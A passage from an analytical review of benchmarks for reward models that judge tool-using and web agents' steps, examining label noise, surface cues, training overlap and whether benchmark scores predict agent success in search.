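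Chen and colleagues used re-execution in a more limited way. Their system first proposed steps that might have caused a failure, then restarted the run from those points to test what would have happened otherwise. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain may be small partly because re-execution can only choose among the proposed steps, so it cannot help when the right one is missing.

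Checking a random sample of pairs would be more practical. Doing 96 runs for each of 50 pairs, or 4,800 runs in total, would give a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Close pairs would remain undecided, but the estimate would not depend on judgments by a model or annotator.

### How wrong labels change a score

The share of wrong labels limits how far measured accuracy can be from true accuracy. Let a be the true accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the better action, and let e be the label noise, the share of labels that are wrong. Assume that the noise is symmetric, meaning that a label is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reward model prefers the better action.

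The benchmark gives credit in two situations. Either the reward model is right and the label is right, which has probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. In the second situation they agree because a pair has only two possible answers. The observed accuracy is therefore

A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% and label noise of 4%, this gives

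A = 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, even a perfect reward model can score only 1 − e. For example, if a model picks the better of two actions 90% of the time and 4% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, its measured score would be 86.8%, about three points too low. With 10% of the labels wrong, the upper end of the range for ToolPRMBench, the measured score would be 82%.

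Rearranging the formula makes the effect on comparisons clearer:

A = e + a(1 − 2e)

Symmetric label noise multiplies the difference between two reward models' scores by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. With 4% noise, a true gap of ten points appears as 9.2 points, and with 10% noise as 8. The order of the models stays the same on average, but small gaps become harder to distinguish from chance. The noise moves scores towards 50%, so it cannot push a reward model that is right more than half the time below 50% unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

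Ties have a similar effect. If a share q of the pairs contain two equally good actions, and the reward model agrees with the label on half of these, then

A = (1 − q)a + q/2

This is the same formula with e = q/2, so a benchmark in which 8% of the pairs are ties loses as much accuracy as one with 4% of its labels reversed.

The assumption of symmetric noise is doubtful when models have approved the labels. A tested model that resembles the judges will tend to make the same mistakes, and the benchmark will count those mistakes as correct answers. In the extreme case, if 4% of the labels are wrong, a reward model that always agrees with the judges would score 100% although its true accuracy is 96%, and it would rank above a perfect reward model, which would score 96%.

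## What the scores show and what else could produce them

On both ToolPRMBench and WebPRMBench, a small reward model trained by the benchmark's builders beats much larger commercial models. Part of this lead comes from better judgement, but much of it comes from test cases that resemble the training data. Some other models score lower than random guessing, which a lack of knowledge alone would not explain.

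### ToolPRMBench by subset

Li and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of nine, with the number of test cases in each subset. The averages give each subset equal weight, and the last column is calculated from the others. All three ToolPRM models started as Qwen3-4B and trained on BFCL and ToolSandbox cases. Of the three, only ToolPRM-CoT learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-5-mini.

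| Model | GTA (118) | ToolTalk (86) | BFCL (111) | ToolSandbox (130) | Average | Average without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% | 55.8% |
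| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 69.4% | 36.9% | 67.0% | 50.8% | 55.4% |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% | 76.0% |

These subsets are small, so a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about nine points on either side, or nearly eleven on ToolTalk. The true uncertainty may be greater, because offline sampling can take several cases from one golden trajectory, and a single misreading of the task may cause errors on all of them. The three commercial models' averages are within two points of each other, so the benchmark does not establish which is best.

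The commercial models score 82% to 93% on GTA and ToolTalk, whose cases probably come from offline sampling. On the online subsets they score 41% to 46% (BFCL) and 70% to 84% (ToolSandbox). Errors from full runs may be harder to judge, but different tools, tasks and reference answers could also explain the gap, because the subsets differ in source benchmark as well as sampling method.

The scores give a reason to doubt that online sampling is the main cause. GPT-5 does slightly better on ToolSandbox than on ToolTalk, and the two online subsets differ by 24 to 40 points for the commercial models. Collecting errors both online and offline from the same tasks would separate the effect of the sampling method from the effect of the tasks. BFCL would suit this because it has both reference answers and a working environment.

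Li's team also concludes that larger models make better judges, but the scores don't consistently support this. The Qwen3 scores support it on three subsets but not on BFCL, where the smallest model scores 36.7% and the largest 35.2%. In the LLaMA-3 family, the ToolSandbox score falls from 50.7% for the model with 3 billion parameters to 36.0% for the one with 70 billion.

### A lead that depends on one subset

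ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average, 78.6%, but only because of the BFCL subset. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0%, about eight or nine points behind the commercial models.

ToolPRM-GRPO was trained on 243 other BFCL cases. None of them shared an instruction with a test case, but they could involve the same tools. If the model learned from them that this version of cp accepts only files in the current directory, it could apply that rule to new requests. This would be useful in a reward model for a fixed set of tools, but it would not be evidence of better judgement with unfamiliar ones.

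GTA and ToolTalk are the better test of unfamiliar tools, because neither supplied any cases for the main training. Li's team reports that accuracy outside the training data fell by 20.4% for ToolPRM-Base and 13.6% for ToolPRM-CoT, but rose by 21.8% for ToolPRM-GRPO. These figures are relative changes, and they match the average over GTA and ToolTalk compared with the untrained Qwen3-4B:

| Model | Average over GTA and ToolTalk | Relative change |
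|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 64.9% | – |
| ToolPRM-Base | 51.6% | −20.4% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 56.0% | −13.6% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 79.0% | +21.8% |

ToolPRM-GRPO gains about fourteen points on 204 cases, which is too much to be due to chance. Reinforcement learning taught this small model something that transfers, and raised its score to the level of the untrained Qwen3-14B, which scores 77.4% on the same cases. The commercial models still score higher, at 85% to 92%.

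Training greatly improved the other two models on BFCL and ToolSandbox, where the test cases were familiar, but made them worse on GTA and ToolTalk. A developer who tested only on the first two benchmarks would miss this and conclude that training had made the models better judges. Only ToolPRM-GRPO is well ahead of the largest open models, although Li's team writes that all the ToolPRMs are. Qwen3-14B, without any special training, scores higher on average than ToolPRM-Base and almost exactly the same as ToolPRM-CoT.

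### Why GPT-5 fails on labels it helped to check

GPT-5's score of 44.1% on BFCL is odd, because GPT-5 had itself voted for every label that passed unanimously.

With 111 cases, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score runs from about 35% to 53%, so the model may do no worse than random guessing on this subset. But chance can't explain why 13 of the 14 models that Li's team did not train score below 50% on BFCL. Qwen3-4B scores 30.1%, and random guessing would score that low less than once in ten thousand runs. Most models must share some reason for preferring the action that the benchmark labels wrong.

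GPT-5 may have scored as it did partly because it voted against many BFCL labels, was outvoted, and then gave the same answers in the test. But if a majority decided the split votes, this can't explain all of its errors. GPT-5 got 62 of the 111 cases wrong and Claude-4.5-haiku, which also voted, got 60 wrong, so at least 11 cases were wrong for both (62 + 60 − 111). If both had voted as they later answered, the labels in those cases would have lost the vote two to one. Either human checkers restored those cases, or at least one of the models changed its answer.

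The wording of the questions could have changed an answer. In the vote, the models judged whether the chosen action was strictly better than the rejected one. That wording suggests the answer is yes, and models tend to approve what they are shown, as Fan and colleagues found for single steps. The test prompt is neutral between Action1 and Action2, but its criterion is which one "could help to finish the task". In the file-copying case, that may favour the invalid cp call, which appears to finish the task, over the cd call, which only prepares for it.

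ToolPRM-GRPO was given yet another prompt, a request for the correct intermediate step, which is a useful hint in a case like this one. Some of the 42-point gap between ToolPRM-GRPO and GPT-5 on BFCL may therefore come from the prompts rather than the models. Testing both models with the same prompt would show how much.

Wrong labels could also explain the low score, but far more of them would have to be wrong than the human check suggests. If GPT-5's true accuracy on BFCL is 85%, about the same as on the other subsets, the formula for symmetric label noise implies that nearly 60% of the labels would have to be wrong to bring its score down to 44.1%. People agreed with the models' verdicts in 96 of 100 sampled cases. If BFCL made up the same share of that sample as of the benchmark, about 36 of the cases came from BFCL, and people disputed at most four of them. For label errors to explain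 the score, the checkers would have to have made many of the same mistakes as the models.

The success of ToolPRM-GRPO suggests that the labels follow a pattern, because a model can't learn random errors from 243 cases and then predict them in new ones. The pattern may come from the real rules of the tools, which other models miss because ordinary software behaves differently, or from the way the language model wrote the corrections. For example, if that model often corrected an error by inserting a preparatory call, a trained reward model could learn to score such calls higher whether or not they were needed.

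The policy that produced the rejected actions also matters, but Li and colleagues do not name it, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5 was judging its own mistakes. Their paper does not settle which of these explanations is right. Asking GPT-5 both the voting question and the test question for the same 111 cases, and reporting the results separately for unanimous and split votes, would narrow the explanations down considerably.

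### Scores below guessing on WebRewardBench

WebRewardBench has the same problem, but it is easier to investigate there because Kim and colleagues report which models supplied the rejected actions and how the judges' scores change with the rating scale. Two of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, also supplied rejected actions, and a model may rate its own mistakes highly.

The table shows step accuracy over all 776 steps, calculated from the results for each part of the benchmark. The judges saw only text and had no checklist of subgoals. They either rated each action from 1 to 5 or labelled it "helpful", "neutral" or "not helpful". Guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

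| Judge | Supplied rejected actions | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | Yes | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 31.7% | 16.2% |

(The paper repeats GPT-4o-mini's results for three labels as its results for ratings with screenshots, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.)

GPT-4o-mini's scores fit the idea that models find it harder to judge their own mistakes, but the other two models' scores do not. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B supplied some of the rejected actions and still scores above chance on both scales. GPT-4o supplied none, yet its accuracy falls by half on the three-label scale, to below chance. GPT-4o judged the same candidates on both scales, so the fall must come from the scale or its wording.

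Ties are the likeliest reason. Suppose a judge gives each of the five actions a random whole-number rating from 1 to 5, and the evaluator counts a case as correct only if the chosen action has the highest rating outright. If the chosen action gets rating r, each of the others falls below it with probability (r − 1)/5. The expected step accuracy is therefore

(1/5) × [0⁴ + (1/5)⁴ + (2/5)⁴ + (3/5)⁴ + (4/5)⁴] ≈ 11.3%

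With three labels, the same calculation gives 7.0%. GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2% and 10.2%, not far above these levels. Kim's team averaged five ratings for each action, which breaks some ties, but not those where a judge gives both actions the same rating every time. For ties in live search, the team says the software executes the action that the policy proposed more often, but it describes no rule for ties in the benchmark.

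Another experiment supports this explanation. Kim's team had its own reward model, Web-Shepherd, produce one response per action and scored the same responses in two ways. One used only the label, such as "Yes" or "No". The other used the probability that the model gave to each label, which almost never produces a tie. Using probabilities instead of labels raised the larger model's step accuracy from 67.4% to 79.2% and its trajectory accuracy from 14.8% to 48.2%.

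Comparing Web-Shepherd, scored by probabilities, with a commercial model that gives plain labels could therefore exaggerate the difference in how well they judge actions. Here the exaggeration is small. The larger Web-Shepherd still reached 82.9% when scored by averaging plain labels from five responses, compared with about 51% for GPT-4o with a checklist.

The reference checklists also raised the scores. In the main results, the judges received a checklist of subgoals for each task. When they had to write their own, GPT-4o's average step accuracy fell from 50.9% to 35.9%, and the larger Web-Shepherd's fell from 86.1% to 81.9%. A reward model in live use has no reference checklist, so the lower figures are more realistic. For the training data, the team had GPT-4o write checklists from the expert's trajectory. If the team made the benchmark's checklists the same way, those checklists outline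 the correct path.

### WebPRMBench and the weight of Mind2Web

Zhang and colleagues tested their own reward model, WebArbiter, against commercial models on WebPRMBench. WebArbiter compares two actions at a time and writes out the principles it applies before it chooses. The table shows best-of-n accuracy.

| Judge | Mind2Web (707) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average |
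|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% | 42.8% |

WebArbiter's nine-point lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from Mind2Web, the same environment that WebArbiter's training pairs came from. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026), which presents a later reward model for web agents, leaves the Mind2Web states out of its evaluation for this reason. On the other 443 states combined, WebArbiter gets about 69.5% right and GPT-5 about 67.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. WebArbiter's score is still impressive for a seven-billion-parameter model that started at about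 40% on those states.

The average also gives AssistantBench's 30 states as much weight as Mind2Web's 707, so one AssistantBench state moves a model's average by 0.8 points. GPT-4o-mini gets three more of those 30 states right than GPT-5, which is very little evidence about either model.

The models differ much less in pairwise accuracy. GPT-4o-mini averages 82.6% and GPT-5 82.1%, although GPT-5 is nearly nine points ahead on best-of-n accuracy. If GPT-5's mistakes fell randomly among the pairs, it would get all four comparisons right at only about 45% of states (0.82⁴). It does so at 65.5%, so its mistakes must cluster on certain states. Confidence intervals that treat the 4,600 pairs as independent will therefore be too narrow.

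Zhang's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Mind2Web pairs by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for choosing the labelled action. Its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 86.0% on Mind2Web but fell from 42.8% to 35.8% on WebArena. Another version, which first learned to imitate written reasoning without explicit principles, reached 94.3% on Mind2Web, higher than WebArbiter itself, and 41.5% on WebArena. Both models should have improved on both benchmarks if they had learned to judge web actions in general, so they seem to have learned how Mind2Web looks or how its builders made the pairs.

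A reward model's score can depend heavily on the benchmark. Web-Shepherd reached 95.7% step accuracy on the 69 WebArena steps in WebRewardBench, but only 43.9% on the 201 WebArena states in WebPRMBench. That gap is too large to be random variation. The two benchmarks use different wrong actions, and a reference checklist helped Web-Shepherd on WebRewardBench. On WorkArena, the smaller Web-Shepherd model gets exactly half of the pairs right.

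WebPRMBench also tests judges that supplied some of its rejected actions, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are not among the named sources, so they should have a clear advantage if judging one's own mistakes greatly reduced accuracy. GPT-5 leads the commercial models, but DeepSeek-R1 averages 59.4%, slightly below GPT-4o. At least ten models contributed errors, so each judge sees its own mistakes less often than on WebRewardBench. A more direct test would compare a judge's accuracy on its own rejected actions with its accuracy on other models'.

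There is also evidence that WebPRMBench measures the ability to pick the right action. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* tested judges that received a prediction of the page each action would lead to. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained on pairs like the benchmark's, averaged 42.8% without the predictions and 54.7% with them. Without that training, it could not have learned how the builders made the pairs. The gain suggests that knowing the consequences of an action helps a judge pick the right one, as it should in a sound test.

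### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature that tends to distinguish chosen from rejected actions but has nothing to do with whether the action is right. A reward model that relies on such a cue will score well until the cue disappears.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Li and colleagues included as a reward model for mathematics, suggest that ToolPRMBench contains cues of this kind. The model scores the right action higher in 69.4% of ToolTalk pairs and 67.0% of ToolSandbox pairs, but in only 29.7% of GTA pairs and 36.9% of BFCL pairs. All four results are too far from 50% to be plausibly due to chance. If the model could generally tell good actions from bad ones, it should be above 50% on every subset. It probably responds to a feature, such as length or format, that right actions tend to have in two of the subsets and wrong actions tend to have in the other two.

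ToolPRM-Base may have picked up a similar cue in training. Its accuracy on GTA is 38.1%, whereas the model it started from scores 63.5%. Forgetting alone would only lower its accuracy to about 50%, so it must have learned a preference that is usually wrong on GTA.

One easily measured cue in WebPRMBench is that typing is much more common among the chosen actions than among the rejected ones. Suppose a judge sees only each action's type and ranks the types by how much more often they occur among chosen actions, with typing first, then selecting from a menu, clicking, scrolling and everything else. If the types of the five candidates at a state are independent, this judge gets about 59% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing, and picks the chosen action at about 30% of states, compared with 20%. Its real advantage is probably smaller, since an empty search box on a page makes typing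 more likely for all the candidates. This cue therefore cannot explain WebArbiter's score, but it could account for much of the difference between guessing and a weak judge such as Qwen2.5-3B, which averages 26.8%.

The rationales are a more serious concern, because many judges receive them along with the actions. Kim's team used Qwen-2.5-VL-72B to add rationales to the experts' actions in the team's training data, and the prompt included a screenshot of the page that each action led to. These rationales can therefore include details from the next page, such as a size filter that only appears after the click. The policy that proposed a rejected action had no access to those details. Kim's team does not say whether the model was also given the next page when it wrote the rationales for WebRewardBench.

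Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter were both trained on this collection, so both could have learned to recognise rationales written with hindsight. If the Mind2Web states in WebPRMBench also have such rationales, that would help explain why training raises accuracy so much on those states and so little elsewhere. Zhang's team filled in missing rationales and cut all rationales to a fixed length, which removes length as a cue but leaves the wording as a possible one.

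Zhang and colleagues describe a failure in live search that shows how strongly a rationale can influence a judge. The user wanted to set a status message on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. One candidate's rationale was to choose the "Set status" option, element 6678, but its action clicked on element 6780. WebArbiter had listed correct element references among its principles, yet it judged the stated intention instead of the action, approved the click and preferred this candidate. A benchmark could test for this influence by removing the rationales, or by having one model write all five rationales at a state under the same conditions.

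The order of the actions can also affect scores. If a judge tends to pick the first action, its score will be too high when the correct action is usually first and too low when it is usually second. Zhang's team varied the position of the correct action in WebPRMBench. Li's team shuffled the two actions in its training data but does not say whether it did so in the test. A fixed order could not by itself explain GPT-5's score on BFCL, since GPT-5 scores over 80% on the other three subsets, but it could distort the scores of small models whose choices are often uncertain. Showing each pair in both orders and counting only consistent answers would remove the problem but require twice as many comparisons. WebRewardBench avoids the problem because its judges rate each action separately.

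### Judging the candidates without the history

A simple experiment would measure many of these cues at once by showing the judge the candidate actions without the instruction or the history. If the judge still scored above chance, the excess couldn't come from understanding the situation. The main results on ToolPRMBench, WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench come from judges that saw the history, so they don't show how much of each score depends on it.

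Some of the accuracy in such an experiment would be legitimate, because some actions are bad in almost any situation, such as a call with a missing argument, and a reward model should reject them. If a judge scored 70% without the history and 85% with it, the 70% would reflect both legitimate general knowledge and surface cues. The experiment would still show that only 15 points came from reading the history, which is the part of the task that matters most when an agent's run is long.

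*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* uses the closest published test, but to train and test predictions, not to rank actions. A judge reads a description of a page and decides which of two real pages it matches, without seeing the instruction or the history. The two pages result from different actions at the same point, and neither action counts as good or bad, so the judge can't find the answer by looking for the better page. Action benchmarks could copy this part of the design. With descriptions by GPT-4o, the judge was correct 49.4% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing, so the descriptions evidently helped little.

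A benchmark of actions could achieve the same balance by using each pair of actions twice, with the labels reversed the second time. In the dentist example, checking the calendar is right and moving the appointment at once is wrong. In a second case, the user asks for the move even if it causes a clash, so the labels swap. A judge that ignored the instruction would pick the same action both times and score exactly 50%, whatever cues the actions contained.

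## Whether a higher score gives a better agent

A benchmark's ranking is useful to a developer if the reward models near the top also help an agent finish more tasks. The ToolPRMBench, WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench papers each tested this by using reward models to guide an agent in best-of-n search. Agents mostly did better with higher-scoring reward models, but the experiments are small, and in one comparison the agent did better with the lower-scoring model.

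### Best-of-8 search with tools

Li and colleagues used different models as judges in best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL. On both, a model's accuracy on ToolPRMBench had a strong positive correlation with how much it improved the agent. Models with an accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse.

The account of the experiment omits how many tasks the agent attempted and how many models were included. If the models all came from the benchmark's leaderboard, there were at most 17, and the measured accuracy of each could be off by up to nine points either way.

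The BFCL correlation may depend on a single model, ToolPRM-GRPO, which scores 86.4% there, while the other 16 models score between 30% and 58%. If all 17 were included, and ToolPRM-GRPO improved the agent while the others had no effect, the correlation would still be 0.84. ToolPRM-GRPO also trained on BFCL cases, and Li's team doesn't say whether the search avoided the instructions in those cases. GTA is better evidence because the models' scores are spread fairly evenly from 30% to 92% and none of the main training data came from it.

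The harm done by low-scoring models is evidence about why nearly every model that Li's team did not train scores below 50% on BFCL. If wrong labels caused the low scores, these models would be choosing better actions than their scores indicate, and they should have helped the agent. If the harm occurred on BFCL and not only on GTA, it suggests that the models do misjudge these actions. GPT-5 would be the most informative case, since it scores 87.3% on GTA and 44.1% on BFCL. If both scores are sound, it should help the agent on GTA but not on BFCL.

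### Web-Shepherd as a guide

Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected outcome checks. At each step, the policy generated 20 responses, and its five most frequent actions became the candidates. The judge scored all five, and the software executed the highest-scoring one.

The table compares the agents' success rates with the judges' step accuracy on the WebArena part of WebRewardBench. The step accuracies come from the test in which judges that used checklists wrote their own, since nobody supplies a reference checklist in live use.

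| Judge | Step accuracy | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 5.8% | 15.75% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 30.4% | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 89.9% | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 94.2% | 34.55% | 39.39% |

With the larger Web-Shepherd, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 57 tasks instead of 39, slightly more than GPT-4o completed without search. The 95% confidence interval for this 18-task gain runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. The GPT-4o agent completed 13 more tasks with the larger Web-Shepherd, but the interval for that gain, about −2 to 18 percentage points, includes zero. Still, both sizes of Web-Shepherd helped both agents, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

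The benchmark and the search put the four judges in the same order. This would happen by chance once in 24 times if the judges were unrelated, but they are two pairs of closely related judges, so the evidence is weaker than that. The size of the gain is also hard to predict from the score. The smaller Web-Shepherd's step accuracy is about 60 points higher than that of GPT-4o-mini with a checklist, but the agent's success rate is only 8 points higher with it.

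### What a judge has to beat

A judge that guesses does no harm if the candidates are ordinary samples from the policy, because picking one at random is the same as sampling once. In Kim's search, guessing can make the agent worse, because each distinct action appears only once among the candidates, however often the policy proposed it. Suppose the policy proposes the right action in 12 of its 20 responses and four different wrong actions in two responses each. The policy alone would take the right action 60% of the time, while a judge guessing among the five candidates would take it 20% of the time.

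This may be why GPT-4o-mini without a checklist hurt performance so much. It also means some of Web-Shepherd's gain could come from the 20 responses instead of the scores. A search that always executed the most frequent action would separate the two effects, but Kim's team reports no such comparison.

More generally, let q be the chance that the policy's own choice is right, c the chance that the candidates include a right action, and s the chance that the judge then picks a right one. Search helps at that step if

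c × s > q

The judge helps a weak policy with q = 0.60 and c = 0.85 only if s is above 71%. For a stronger policy with q = 0.85 and c = 0.95, s must be above 89%, so the same judge can help the weaker agent and hurt the stronger one.

The results fit this pattern. When GPT-4o-mini judged with a checklist, the weaker agent completed one more task and the GPT-4o agent completed eight fewer, although a difference of eight tasks could be chance. The larger Web-Shepherd also helped the GPT-4o agent less than the weaker one. On the 32 GitLab tasks, where the GPT-4o agent did best on its own, adding Web-Shepherd lowered the number of completed tasks from 18 to 15.

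Step accuracy on a benchmark estimates s for cases with exactly one right action among five. It doesn't measure q or c, so a developer can't tell from the score alone whether search will improve a particular agent.

### A ranking that search reversed

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search with WebArbiter, also with five candidates per step. WebArbiter compares two actions at a time, so they chose among the candidates with a knockout tournament. The table shows the results beside best-of-n accuracy on the WebArena states of WebPRMBench.

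| Judge | Best-of-n accuracy | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.7% | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 43.9% | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 68.7% | 40.5% | 47.0% |

WebArbiter has the highest score on WebPRMBench and produces the best agents. But GPT-4o-mini scores 13 points higher than Web-Shepherd, although it barely improved the agent and Web-Shepherd helped much more. GPT-4o-mini also has the higher pairwise accuracy, at 78.2% compared with 68.3%. A developer who used WebPRMBench to choose between these two judges would have picked the worse one, while WebRewardBench ranks them correctly.

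The source of the wrong actions may partly explain this. GPT-4o-mini, the policy in half of these searches, was one of three sources of wrong actions for WebRewardBench but one of at least ten for WebPRMBench. Fewer of WebPRMBench's cases therefore resemble the choices a judge faces here. Using more sources makes a benchmark fairer to models in general but less informative about how well a judge will work with one agent.

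The comparison between Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter is less reliable than the table suggests. Zhang's team took the results for Web-Shepherd and for no search from Kim's paper. The team's own percentages are consistent with a set of 155 tasks, whereas Kim's are consistent with all 165. On those totals, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 63 of 155 tasks (40.6%) with WebArbiter and 57 of 165 (34.5%) with Web-Shepherd. If the agent failed all ten missing tasks with Web-Shepherd, its rate on the other 155 would be 36.8%, and WebArbiter's lead would shrink from about six points to about four.

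The two teams also got different results with the same judge and agent. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the GPT-4o agent completed 26.7% of the tasks in Kim's tests and 32.3% in Zhang's. That gap is about as large as WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd, so much of the lead could come from chance or from differences in how the teams ran the search. Running both reward models on the same tasks with the same software would show how much of it comes from the models themselves.

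### Choosing among finished runs

Fan and colleagues tested judges on a different kind of selection, in which each judge chose one of eight finished runs for each GAIA research question. This measures whether a judge can identify good work, but not whether it can prevent a harmful action.

The judges chose a run in several ways. One method took the first run that the judge predicted to be successful, and another took the run with the largest share of steps labelled correct. A two-stage method filtered the runs by predicted success, then used the step labels to choose among those that remained. The table shows how often the chosen run was right, along with each judge's StepAcc on the GAIA part of AgentProcessBench.

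| Judge | StepAcc | Predicted success | Share of correct steps | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.3% | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 53.1% | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.8% | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.2% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to the predicted outcome improved the choices of all five judges. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 53 questions, so each question is worth 1.9 points and most of the improvements amount to four questions or fewer. But the fact that every judge improved supports Fan and colleagues' view that step labels add information that a verdict on the outcome lacks.

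The most common answer among the eight runs was right 49.1% of the time. Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash beat this vote by more than one question. At least one of the eight runs was right on 77.4% of the questions, so even the best judge missed seven questions it could have got right.

Gemini 3 Flash labeled steps most accurately, with a StepAcc almost 14 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's, but it chose the right run on three fewer questions. The correlation between StepAcc and two-stage accuracy is about 0.63, but five judges are too few to distinguish this from no correlation.

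Fan's team also found a correlation of 0.81 between the models' StepAcc and their accuracy in predicting whether a run succeeded. This correlation covers all the evaluated models and is much more reliable. However, it compares two measures of the models' judgment, neither of which tests whether an agent improves.

The way a judge combines its step labels can matter as much as the labels themselves. All five judges did worse when they chose the run with the largest number of correct steps instead of the largest share. A count favours long runs, including those that reach a wrong answer after many reasonable steps. Results also changed when the judges labelled each step independently, without the rule that errors propagate to dependent steps. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini 3 Flash from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning rose from 49.1%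 to 52.8%. A benchmark that reports only the accuracy of single labels would not show these effects.

### One right action among many

Pairwise accuracy can mislead because a judge used in search has to rule out every wrong candidate, so one serious mistake is enough for it to fail. If a judge gets 90% of pairs right and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the right action above all four wrong ones 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and above all seven wrong ones 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

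The form of the search changes these odds. In a knockout with eight candidates, the right action has to win only three comparisons, because other matches eliminate most of its rivals. With a 90% chance of winning each comparison, it would win the knockout 73% of the time (0.9³). Best-of-n accuracy on WebPRMBench is stricter because it requires the right action to beat every rival. The candidates in a live search may also include several right actions, which makes the choice easier, or none, in which case no judge can pick a right one.

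Kim's team has some direct evidence that picking the best of several actions is a different problem from choosing between two. It trained one version of Web-Shepherd with one rejected action for each chosen one, and another version with four. The GPT-4o-mini agent scored 24.85% on WebArena-lite when guided by the first version and 32.12% when guided by the second. Kim's team attributes both results to the larger Web-Shepherd model, but the second score and its breakdown by website are identical to the smaller model's in the main results. The first version was also trained on fewer examples in total, which may explain part of the difference.

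Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-n accuracy predicts an agent's performance better than pairwise accuracy does. This is plausible, because best-of-n accuracy measures something closer to what the judge does in search. Their search results can't confirm this, because both measures rank GPT-4o-mini, Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter in the same order on the WebArena states.

### Small errors over a long run

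If a judge's mistakes are independent and it is right on 90% of steps, it will get every step right in only about 35% of ten-step tasks. If a single mistake ruins the task, the agent it guides will fail about two times in three. At 95% accuracy, the judge would get every step right in about 60% of these tasks.

The results on WebRewardBench can show whether mistakes are close to independent. The largest part of the benchmark covers 121 tasks from Mind2Web, averaging 3.4 steps each. The table compares the trajectory accuracy Kim and colleagues measured on these tasks with the value expected from step accuracy alone. All three judges had a reference checklist.

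| Judge | Step accuracy | Expected trajectory accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 79.1% | 45% | 47.1% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 85.9% | 59% | 61.2% |

The measured values are only about two points higher than expected, so independence is a good approximation for these judges. The larger Web-Shepherd scores a high 85.9% on single steps, but at that rate it would get every step right in only about 5% of twenty-step tasks. The hard tasks in Kim's training data are typically that long.

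An agent can still finish a task after a wrong step, so these figures overstate the harm. Suppose the judge errs at 10% of steps and the agent recovers from 60% of those errors. Then only 4% of steps do lasting damage, and the agent completes 66% of ten-step tasks (0.96¹⁰) instead of 35%. The AndroidFlux results suggest that many first errors do little lasting harm, although that study included only recoverable errors. Errors on purchases and deletions also do more harm than errors on searches, but step accuracy counts them equally.

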